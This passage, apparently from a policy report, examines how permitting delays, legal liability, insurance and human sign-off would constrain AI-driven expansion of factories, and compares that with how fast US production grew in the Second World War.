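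The federal data separately measure only the last step, the agency's decision after it publishes the final statement. That step takes a median of 2.8 months, and for most of the period covered, the rules made agencies wait at least 30 days before deciding. Deciding as soon as that wait ended would therefore cut less than two months from a typical 30-month review. The saving is similar for gas pipelines. According to Soraghan, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission took 178 days to approve a pipeline under President Biden after its staff had finished the environmental documents, and 102 days under President Trump.

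Faster reviews could save much more time in the middle of the process, because queues shrink faster than review times do. In the textbook queue from the previous section, an office running at 80% of capacity with two-week reviews keeps applicants waiting ten weeks. If AI halved the work in each review, the office would run at 40% of capacity and the wait would fall to under two weeks. This could be the largest gain available from AI assistance, and a human could still make the final decision.

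Some waits have little to do with how fast anyone decides. The public needs time to read and comment, and a wildlife survey may have to wait for spring. Agencies can also lose time by working one after another. Two agencies may have to review a project that affects salmon, because salmon live in both rivers and the sea. Herrgott told Soraghan that having both agencies review one project at the same time saved it eight months.

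A federal agency can also save time by studying a whole region or programme once and then writing a shorter review for each site. Zapatka and Landau find that these shorter reviews are faster at the median, although their figures exclude the time spent on the original study. Only about 12% of the fuller reviews of low-carbon energy are either these broad studies or the site reviews that follow them.

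Power plants in Texas connect to the grid faster partly because the grid operator lets them connect before the network has room for all their power, then limits their output when lines are full. Rand and colleagues find that developers wait an average of about 23 months for an agreement under this "connect and manage" approach, compared with 35 months for a similar service elsewhere.

Plants that opened in 2024 typically needed another 35 months after the agreement. That figure comes from a sample of about a quarter of completed plants, so subtracting it from the 55-month total would be unreliable. In California, the typical solar project took more than four years after signing. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to problems outside the connection process, including finding buyers for the power, getting other permits and waiting for transmission lines.

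The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports strong regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. This may well be true as long as construction stays slow.

### What developers pay to skip the wait

During a delay, the owner pays interest, or gives up other earnings, on money already spent on land and designs. The site produces nothing, so people go without the homes or goods it would have supplied. Staff and consultants have to be paid to deal with the process. Some projects fail during the wait because a lender pulls out or prices change.

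The costs of delay are hard to add up from company accounts, which are private. Soltas and Gruber instead use land sales in Los Angeles, where a landowner can obtain every permit for a proposed building and then sell the land and permits together. The extra price a developer pays for land with permits measures how much skipping the process is worth.

Soltas and Gruber followed the same plots over time, comparing how the asking or sale price changed when a plot gained its permits with how prices changed on plots that stayed unpermitted. Owners may seek permits for better land, so simply comparing land with and without permits would mislead. The data cover about 96,000 properties listed between 1995 and 2024. A language model determined from the estate agents' descriptions which properties had permits, and people checked about 7,400 of the listings by hand.

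Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or about $48 per square foot, which is roughly $770,000 for the median approved property. The premium equals about 36% of the cost of construction and explains about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in the city. Permitting adds almost nothing to the cost of construction in the neighbourhoods where that gap is smallest, and around 85% where it is largest.

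Interest alone could account for much of this. The median approved property had taken three years to get from purchase to permit, and an investor who needs to earn 10% a year has to sell for 33% more after three years to break even. Soltas and Gruber, who also count the risk that a project never gets finished, attribute 27 to 45 of the 50 percentage points to waiting, depending on what they adjust for. They attribute the rest to the expense of dealing with the process, although they can't rule out from their data that waiting explains all 50 points.

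Approval before the land sale also seems to save projects that would otherwise stall. Soltas and Gruber estimate that about 35% of projects would be complete four years after the sale without prior approval, and that prior approval raises that share by 8 to 12 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than the price evidence because developers rarely build on the same plot twice. The estimate therefore compares different plots, and quicker developers may be the ones who buy approved land.

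Part of the premium pays for information. Buyers pay more for approval in areas with more lead pollution, perhaps because the process shows whether a site has problems. Soltas and Gruber calculate that resolving this uncertainty could explain up to 40% of the premium. If a city issued permits without checking sites, developers would avoid the wait but wouldn't get this information.

In a preliminary draft of *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, Gabriel and Kung (2023) estimate that cutting Los Angeles approval times by 25% would raise the rate of housing production by at least 11%. The averages GlobeSt reports, 1.5 years for approval and 3.9 years for the whole project, imply a similar increase. Cutting approval time by a quarter saves about four and a half months per project, which lets a developer complete about 11% more projects in a given period.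 The gain lasts only if developers use the time saved to start their next project sooner. If they just build the same projects a few months earlier, production rises only temporarily.

#### From apartments to factories

No comparable estimate seems to exist for factories, and the Los Angeles percentages don't apply to them. Raw land in Los Angeles costs about 72% as much as the building, so roughly two-fifths of the money is tied up before construction starts, compared with the tenth that the previous section assumed for a factory. At 10% interest, a three-year wait adds about 14% to the combined cost of land and building in Los Angeles, but only about 3% to the cost of the factory.

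Delay would cost more in a fast-growing economy, where investors have better uses for their money. If they could earn 50% a year elsewhere, the same three-year wait would add 24% to the cost of the factory.

The number of abandoned projects is also a poor measure of loss. Rand and colleagues report that developers had withdrawn 72% of the grid requests they made between 2000 and 2019, and that only 19% had led to a working plant. Some of the withdrawn projects were good but ran out of time or money, while others were weak and the studies rightly stopped them. Late withdrawals do the most damage, because engineers may have to redo their studies for everyone else in the queue. Late withdrawals may be getting rarer, since Interconnection.fyi finds that projects withdrawn in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024.

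### What the reviews prevent

The premium in Los Angeles measures what approval is worth to a developer. It doesn't include what tenants lose when there are fewer homes, or anything the neighbours gain from the review. Nobody has produced an equally good estimate of those gains, for housing or for factories.

Reviews change projects. Micron, for example, had to clear its trees before bats began nesting. Boling told Soraghan that public comments alert agencies and developers to problems they had missed. Agencies have to address those problems anyway, and an agency that skips public comments may first learn about them in court. In such cases, a review prevents later delays, which makes up for some of the time it takes.

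Without a review, people can lose the chance to learn about a project before construction starts. Willson (2026), in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, identified at least 26 data centres that developers were building in streams and wetlands with streamlined federal water permits, and dozens more with no wetlands permit. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling had narrowed the law. Near Canton, Ohio, where residents petitioned against one of the 26, a nurse practitioner learned about the project when construction equipment was already on the site, months after the federal government had issued the permit without asking for comments. Willson's count does not measure the damage to the wetlands.

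Some estimates of the harm avoided by environmental rules as a whole are very large. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would bring benefits worth about $2 trillion in 2020, mostly from fewer early deaths, at a cost of about $65 billion. This is strong evidence for limiting pollution but much weaker evidence for making factories wait, because many of the same limits could apply to a plant that opened without prior review and faced inspections later. Measuring what the wait itself achieves would require comparing the damage from similar projects with and without prior review. That is difficult because when a reviewer catches a mistake on paper, there is no accident to count.

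### Where AI has already lengthened the queue

AI has not yet flooded permit offices with factories, but it has greatly increased the work reaching people who check research papers and software.

Researchers use arXiv to share papers before peer review, and moderators screen each submission. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) as a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

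A limit on submissions per person can't hold down the total if more people submit. It also treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone with three weak ones. A permit office that limited how many applications each company could file would have both problems, and companies could get around the limit by setting up subsidiaries.

In software, AI finds security flaws faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since some repairs may not have reached the list yet.

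After a maintainer reads the report, someone still has to confirm that the flaw is real, write or check a repair, and make sure that it doesn't break anything else. AI can help with each of these steps, but a maintainer who accepts repairs without checking them could introduce new flaws. Waiting is more dangerous here than it usually is for a factory permit, because any attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it until it is fixed.

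## How does legal liability keep people in the loop?

Companies delay their own projects to get human approval even where no regulator requires it. A manufacturer may insist that a senior engineer approve every change to a production line, or that its lawyers read every large contract. Companies do this largely because of legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused.

An AI system owns nothing and has no licence to lose, so an injured person has to sue the people and companies who built or used it. In an ordinary negligence case, those defendants can win by showing that they took reasonable care, and a record that a competent person checked the decision helps them show this. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* lists evidence of human oversight in high-stakes decisions among the records that companies using AI may need. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May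 Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Insurers care about these records too, because they pay if the company loses.

### From an engineer's signature to a lawsuit

In the United States, an engineer who seals structural drawings must hold a state licence and have done or directed the work. The building department relies on the seal when it issues a permit, and the contractor builds from the drawings. If the structure fails, injured people generally have to prove that the engineer was less careful than a competent engineer would have been, and that this caused their injuries. Other engineers testify about what a competent engineer would have checked. The engineer's insurer pays up to the policy limit, and the engineering firm owes the rest. A state board can also take away the engineer's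 licence.

In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway and down to the lower one. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one and the load on the upper walkway's connections doubled. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether those connections would hold. Victims and their families received more than $100 million in settlements and judgments. Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the plans and the project engineer who worked under him, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

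Nobody did the calculation that the seal was supposed to guarantee, so the seal did not prevent the collapse. But it established who was responsible for the omission, which gives other engineers a strong reason to check. An AI system could do such a calculation in moments, so an engineer could review and seal the result much sooner. But an engineer who sealed it without understanding it would repeat the mistake made in Kansas City.

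### When a review is worth a company's while

Suppose a company could spend a week reviewing the design of a robot factory before building it. The review costs $200,000 in wages and lost production. Without it, the factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $500 million of harm, and the review would prevent four out of five such accidents. The review therefore prevents $400,000 of harm on average (0.8 × 0.001 × $500 million). A company that had to pay for all the harm would do the review.

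| Situation | What the company expects to pay after an accident | Expected damages the review saves | Does the review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all the harm | $500 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| The law caps damages at $100 million | $100 million | $80,000 | No |
| The company has only $50 million and no insurance | $50 million | $40,000 | No |
| Victims can prove fault in one case out of three | $167 million on average | $133,000 | No |

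The review prevents the same harm in every row, so society would always gain from it. The company gains only if it expects to pay at least $250 million after an accident.

The third row describes what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. The situation in the fourth row could be common with AI, because an accident might involve a model from one company, site data from another and robots from a third, and each could plausibly blame the others.

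Faster growth also makes delay more expensive. If a week's delay cost $1 million because the factory would otherwise be making more robots, even a company facing full liability would skip the review, and on these numbers it would be right to. A permit office has no comparable reason to drop a check when waiting becomes more expensive. This is a good argument for using liability instead of permits, but only if companies would have to pay for nearly all the harm they cause.

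### Who pays for an AI's mistake in late 2026

The European Union has done the most to make manufacturers pay for harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes them liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. It counts software as a product, along with the digital files that direct automated machinery. Neither a contract nor national law may cap an injured person's claim. If several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant need only show that this is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it.

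The directive does less about companies that cannot pay, since it allows but does not require member states to use compensation schemes. It also covers only harm to individuals, and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a faulty AI design caused a fire that destroyed a factory and the house next door, the neighbour could claim under the directive but the factory's owner could not. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter a great deal for AI systems that fail in ways their makers did not expect. Member states can depart from this defence, and Finland will keep excluding it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith.

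Reasonable care is no defence under the directive, so human approval helps a manufacturer only to the extent that it prevents defects. In a negligence case, an approval can help show that a company took reasonable care even if it prevented nothing.

The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, but many countries were late in writing them into national law. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s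 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member considers the EU's AI Act sufficient.

American liability law comes mostly from the states. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault, so the law does little for victims who can't tell which of several companies made the mistake.

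Several proposals in Congress would go further. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). As Hawley outlined it, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Recklessness is usually harder to prove than carelessness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Senate negotiators have also discussed requiring AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The same draft would override state AI laws, so it could weaken liability in some states (Stan, 2026, *Senate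 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Court cases so far offer little guidance on factories. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a count by the insurance broker Gallagher showing that AI-related lawsuits rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Most AI litigation has been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have refused to give chatbots the legal protection that websites have for what their users post. Those rulings make it easier to sue a chatbot's developer, but they don't settle who is liable when an AI-designed building collapses.

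### Could insurers take over from reviewers?

Insurance could fix the judgment-proof problem. If the law in the example required $500 million of coverage, an insurer would have to charge at least $500,000 without the review and $100,000 with it. Even the company with only $50 million would then do the review to get the discount.

Some economists would give insurers a much larger role. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that companies will compete on their ability to insure and guarantee what AI systems do, which it calls "Liability-as-a-Service". Christian Catalini, who co-wrote it, predicts in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that the companies able to understand and underwrite these risks will be the ones that profit. For factories, an insurer might test an AI design system thoroughly once, set a premium for each factory it designs and audit a sample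 of the results. A factory could then start as soon as it was insured, without anyone reviewing it individually.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is an encouraging precedent. It began insuring boilers in 1866, when they often exploded, and sent its own inspectors to check them. Because its profits depended on finding dangerous boilers, it didn't need a government to order the inspections. But boilers exploded one at a time, and often enough for an insurer to learn what made them dangerous.

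AI losses may be harder to insure because many can happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 of the factories in the example, all without the review. If accidents are independent, it can expect about one a year and can cover the $500 million loss by charging $500 million in total premiums, plus a margin for bad years. Now suppose the same AI system designed all 1,000 factories, and a single hidden flaw would make them all fail together. The average yearly loss is still $500 million, but the insurer now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $500 billion, which would bankrupt it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated AI camera approves a whole defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers also have few past AI losses from which to estimate the odds.

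Many insurers are responding by refusing to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims, and another applies to a company's products and finished work. Lyons quotes a definition that includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", so a court might have to decide whether that includes a camera that only passes or fails parts. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. An engineer whose policy has this exclusion could be uninsured when sealing AI-assisted drawings.

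As Verisk describes them, its exclusions make no exception for work that a person has checked. They therefore give companies a reason to avoid AI or carry the loss themselves, but no direct reward for keeping a human in the loop. An insurer that priced the risk could offer that reward, as in the example. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may choose to cover the risk for an extra premium.

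Insurance practice is still unsettled, and most insurers' policies do not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, says there have been very few claims so far and warns that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers still seem far from being able to replace reviewers for anything that could cause a catastrophe.

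### When a government limits liability

Governments have sometimes limited private companies' liability for losses the companies were unwilling to bear. The United States has done this for nuclear power and pandemic medicine, among other things.

In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear power stations if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, and the government agreed to pay up to $500 million beyond the private insurance. Congress later moved most of this cost to the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, every reactor owner in the country would have to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion.

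Above that limit, nobody in the industry owes anything. The Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't guarantee any, so the remaining loss would fall on the victims or on taxpayers. No accident in the United States has exceeded the limit. Insurers paid about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Japan had set no cap on liability, but the state still had to finance much of the bill because the plant's owner couldn't.

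The Act also deals with cases where fault can't be traced. It covers suppliers as well as the plant's owner, and after a major release of radiation the defendants give up the right to argue that they were not at fault, so victims don't have to work out who made the mistake.

The second law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, protects companies more completely. Once the US health secretary issues a declaration, people can't sue those who make, distribute or administer the listed vaccines, drugs and devices, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection covered the vaccine makers in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

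Injured people can apply to a federal fund instead, usually within a year of receiving the product. It pays medical costs and lost income that nobody else covers, but nothing for pain and suffering, so the injured and their families bear the rest. The fund received only about 500 claims in its first decade. By mid-2024 it had received more than 13,000 over COVID-19 products, decided about a quarter of them and paid very few. The manufacturers had avoided a long liability review, while many injured people were still waiting for a decision on their claims.

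A government eager for growth might offer robot factories a similar cap on liability. The example suggests that many companies would then drop reviews they would otherwise have done. In both precedents, though, the government limited liability but kept prior review. Reactors still needed a licence, and vaccines still needed approval or emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, so neither case supports removing permits and liability at the same time.

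### Signing without control

Liability can keep a person in the loop without making anyone safer. A company might hire someone to approve a thousand AI decisions a day, too many to check, mainly so that there is a person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked but had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for inadequately supervising its drivers, and people are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene.

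Shifting liability to one person also weakens deterrence. American employers generally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work, but often not for an independent contractor's. Suppose the company in the example could leave all the liability with an outside engineer who had $2 million of insurance and few other assets. The review would cost $200,000 but reduce the engineer's expected damages by only about $1,600, so the drawings might be signed without a proper review.

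The EU directive makes this harder, because a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party's mistake contributed. California's law lets defendants present evidence of other people's fault, which could include a signature on an approval that nobody had time to check.

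## How fast have economies expanded production in wartime, and what held them back?

The American mobilisation of 1939 to 1945 is the best-documented case of a country quickly expanding its factories. Weapons output doubled about once a year for several years, but much of the growth came from moving workers and materials out of other industries. The government also added many approvals as it dropped others, so the mobilisation doesn't show how fast a country can build once it drops its usual procedures, though people often cite it as proof of this.

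### How fast output doubled

American factories built 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. Rounded official counts fill in the years between.

| Year | Aircraft built | Doubling time at that year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 5,865 | |
| 1940 | 12,800 | 11 months |
| 1941 | 26,300 | 12 months |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 14 months |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 14 months |
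| 1944 | 96,379 | 6 years |

Over the five years, the number of aircraft doubled every 15 months on average. This understates the growth, because a bomber counts the same as a trainer and the early years include thousands of light civilian planes. The historian Tassava reports an output index that rose 28-fold between 1939 and 1943, doubling every 10 months on average.

Shipyards sped up even more abruptly. Sixteen yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, which were standard cargo ships. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) reports that the four largest yards took between 159 and 273 days to build each of their first ones. Gropman puts the typical time at 105 days in July 1942 and just over 50 less than a year later. Halving the build time in about 11 months would let each berth deliver ships twice as fast. Build times then fell only to about 40 days by the end of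 the war. Output per worker grew more slowly, by about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years.

Car plants took about six months to convert. In January 1942 the government ordered carmakers to stop making cars, and the last one left the line on 10 February. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that the industry's defence work grew by 46% in the next two months, a doubling time of under four months. By July an estimated 95% of the industry was working on defence. Trucks and jeeps were easier to produce than aircraft or tanks, though. Tassava notes that carmakers contributed little to aircraft production until 1943. Tanks needed new buildings. The government began building a tank plant for Chrysler in Detroit in September 1940 and finished it the following April, but it reached full operation only in early 1942.

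The table sets these increases beside the growth of the wider economy. The machine-tool figures are approximate.

| Output | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1940–43 | 331 to 29,497 | 6 months |
| Aircraft (index) | 1939–43 | 28-fold | 10 months |
| Ships (index) | 1939–43 | 18-fold | 11 months |
| Machine tools (value) | 1939–42 | 6.5-fold | 13 months |
| Aluminium | 1939–43 | 5.6-fold | 19 months |
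| Steel | 1939–43 | 2-fold | 4 years |
| Whole economy | 1939–44 | 1.5-fold | 8 years |

Aircraft and ship production kept pace with the one-year doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robots. Tank production grew faster, but it started from almost nothing, much like humanoid robot production today. Steel production and the economy as a whole grew far more slowly. The war effort's share of national output rose from less than 2% in 1939 to 40% in 1944, so the country was largely redirecting resources it already had.

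Binder's calculation of the quickest route to a fast-growing economy shows roughly the same pattern, with machinery doubling within months and energy taking years. The United States got round its energy limit by running existing power stations harder. Generating capacity grew only 26% between 1939 and 1944. The government stopped most power-station construction in 1942, waived federal regulations and had utilities pool their supply, and the country never had to ration electricity because of a power shortage. An economy can use up its spare capacity only once, so this approach would not support repeated doublings.

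### The approvals that the government dropped

Before the war, the Army had to advertise for bids and normally give the contract to the lowest bidder. This protected taxpayers from overpaying but left the Army with many different truck models. On 2 July, an act of the U.S. Congress (1940) let the War Department sign contracts without advertising them and suspended limits on military construction. In March 1942 Donald Nelson, the head of the new War Production Board, told all military buyers to negotiate their contracts. Time's *Competitive Bidding Out* reported that speed of delivery now mattered more than price.

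Contracts also became less exact. Nobody knew what a new bomber would cost, so the government often agreed to pay the manufacturer's approved costs plus a fixed fee. During the First World War, it had sometimes paid a percentage of costs instead, which rewarded waste, and *Acquisition in World War II* notes that Congress soon outlawed the practice. In the Second World War, officials could also reopen a contract and recover excess profits. They were auditing prices afterward instead of reviewing them beforehand, which makes sense for money because a company can pay back the excess.

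In 1941, the Office of Production Management, the civilian agency that coordinated production, required the Army and Navy to clear every contract above $50,000 with it. Wanek reports that the agency raised the threshold to $1 million because the process was so cumbersome.

Until 1942 the most important approval had to come from factory owners, who could refuse to convert their plants to war production. Carmakers were reluctant because car sales had only just recovered from the Depression and tools for making tanks would be nearly useless after the war. William Knudsen, who led the Office of Production Management and had been president of General Motors, persuaded them to cut car production by about 20% from August 1941. They agreed partly because he measured the cut from a record year. A rival agency then announced a 50% cut without consulting him, and after much argument the government settled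 on 43%. The order of January 1942 ended the negotiations. By then the War Production Board could also compel any producer to accept war orders and could requisition property.

### The approvals that it added

From 1940 the government also created approvals that factories had never needed in peacetime. The National Defense Advisory Commission issued priority rules that required suppliers to fill the most urgent orders first. In October 1941 another agency halted non-essential construction to save materials for war plants. By the end of 1942, about 60 orders restricted nearly 1,000 consumer products.

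The government also froze many prices at their March 1942 levels. Tassava reports that inflation fell from an annual rate of 10.3% to 3.5% while the strictest controls lasted, then jumped to 28% in the six months after they ended. The controls therefore seem to have postponed some inflation until after the war.

The priority system worked badly because a high rating gave a factory a place in the queue but did not guarantee it metal, and the military gave high ratings to more orders than the mills could fill. In November 1942, more than 10,000 tanks were late because there was not enough steel for their tracks. Gropman cites the historian Alan Milward, who found that the government had helped build whole factories that had no chance of getting enough raw materials. Officials also misjudged how much material they needed. One military board estimated that a four-million-man army would require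 25,000 tons of copper over two years, but the true figure was nearly a million tons.

The War Production Board announced its answer, the Controlled Materials Plan, that same month. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and the process started again every quarter:

1. Each manufacturer listed the metal that went into one unit of its product. Subcontractors sent their lists to the main contractor, which added its own needs and passed the total to the agency buying the product, such as the Navy.
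2. The agency worked out how much metal its whole programme needed and asked the Board for it.
3. A committee at the Board compared all the requests with the metal available that quarter and decided how much each agency would get.
4. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, which kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors. Each share was permission to buy a stated amount of metal.

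The plan was an approval loop, since a factory without an allotment could not buy the metal and had to stop. It was also expensive to run because it took up many thousands of people. The Board as a whole employed about 20,000.

The committee could still speed up production. Suppose the mills can make 10 million tons of steel in a quarter and manufacturers want 13 million. If everyone starts work anyway, many tanks will sit unfinished for lack of a few parts. If the committee first cuts the programmes to 10 million tons, the same steel will produce more finished tanks. The committee also approved whole programmes before the quarter began, so a factory that planned ahead didn't have to wait for approval of each purchase. Permits are harder to approve in bulk because they often depend on a particular site.

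### Did cutting red tape cause the speed?

The timing suggests that production did not speed up simply because the government loosened its controls. The Army could negotiate contracts from the summer of 1940, but only 8% of the car industry's workforce had moved to defence production by then, and most plants converted only after the government stopped car production. Aircraft output kept growing while the government added controls on materials and prices.

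Simpler contracts helped. Before the war, the Army gave some companies small contracts without competition so they could learn to make a weapon. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that one of these let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. But that contract helped partly because it came early, and several other things changed at about the same time.

**Idle capacity.** The number of unemployed Americans fell from about 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944. Gropman argues that wartime production was no "miracle", because output started from a depressed level. Industrial production rose 45% between 1941 and 1944, not much more than its peacetime rise of 38% between 1921 and 1924. Aircraft plants with spare capacity met new orders largely by putting it to use, while plants already at capacity became more productive.

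**Money and guaranteed orders.** The US government paid for 6% of industrial construction in 1939 and 92% in 1942, when total industrial construction was 16 times larger. Government money mattered most for machine tools, the machines that cut metal parts for other machines. About 200 small firms made most of them. Many were afraid to expand because orders might stop and bankrupt them, so customers waited 6 to 12 months for a tool. Faster permits would not have removed that fear. The Defense Plant Corporation, a government body, began ordering tools before factories asked for them and kept a pool ready.

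**Early foreign orders.** Britain had bought $2.7 billion of American goods by the end of 1940, a year before the United States entered the war. The economic historian Alexander Field (2025) plays down the early build-up in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculating that factories had completed only 1 in 12 of the period's military aircraft by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The early orders still mattered because they paid for plants and tools as well as finished weapons. Industrial construction in 1941 was already eight times its 1939 level.

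**Learning by repetition.** Earlier researchers had found that each time a shipyard doubled the number of ships it had built, the hours of work per ship fell by 12% to 24%. Thompson argues that much of this fall came from better equipment. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, the original plans account for only about a third of what the government eventually invested. The rest bought equipment such as larger cranes and more welding machines. His 1997 draft attributed almost none of the fall in hours to learning, though the published 2001 version gave learning a larger role.

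Nobody can fully separate these causes, because they arrived together. I think red tape had some effect, but public money and guaranteed orders probably did more than simpler contracts, because they gave companies a reason to build and not just permission.

#### More weapons from less efficient factories

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) also disputes the idea that the war made American manufacturing more efficient. He finds that total factor productivity, the output that industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. By 1944, factories were producing about a tenth less from the same labour and capital than in 1941. He calculates productivity growth by subtracting 70% of the growth in labour and 30% of the growth in capital from the growth in output.

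The main reason was the sudden change of products. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats Field's comparison with Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A, when output fell from 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Shortages made things worse by leading factories to hoard materials and forcing them to stop and start production.

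The wartime productivity figures are uncertain. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24, and there is no market price to show whether it was worth three of them. If it was, productivity fell by less than the figures suggest. Field therefore relies more on comparing 1941 with 1948, both largely peacetime years, and finds that productivity fell by 1.4% a year between them. The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical. But even if Field is right, weapons output could still soar because the country put so many more people and machines to work making weapons.

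### The price of haste

In January 1943 the day-old tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while moored in calm water in Oregon. Ten other ships had already developed serious fractures. Thompson counts 103 Liberty ships that had been sunk or endangered by fractures by 1946, and another 291 with less serious ones. Together they made up about 15% of the Liberty fleet.

Inspectors had known that speed might reduce quality. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, told inspectors and shipyards that finishing ships early mattered more than "the high measure of perfection required for full durability". Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders filled gaps with loose pieces of metal and welded over them.

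Thompson finds that Calship's quickly built ships were more likely to crack. As the direct labour used to build a ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, the ship's estimated chance of a fracture within two and a half years rose from about zero to a third. Design changes in spring 1943 cut that to about a tenth.

Stricter inspection of welds would have prevented only some of the fractures. Engineers later established that the steel could become brittle in the cold and that the square corners of the hatches concentrated stress. In a welded hull, a crack could also spread through joints where a riveted seam might have stopped it. Reviewers in 1941 did not understand all of this, so a longer review might have missed it too. A quicker response to the first ten failures might have saved more ships. Building slowly would also have done harm, because submarines were sinking ships faster than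 expected in early 1942.

Ford planned to mass-produce B-24 bombers like cars at its Willow Run plant near Detroit, but the Army kept changing the design. The first 372 changes took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Ford completed fewer than 60 bombers there in 1942, and the Army used many of the early ones for training. In 1943 a Senate committee reported that, until recently, the plant had not made a bomber fit for combat. In 1944 the plant was making more than 400 bombers a month.

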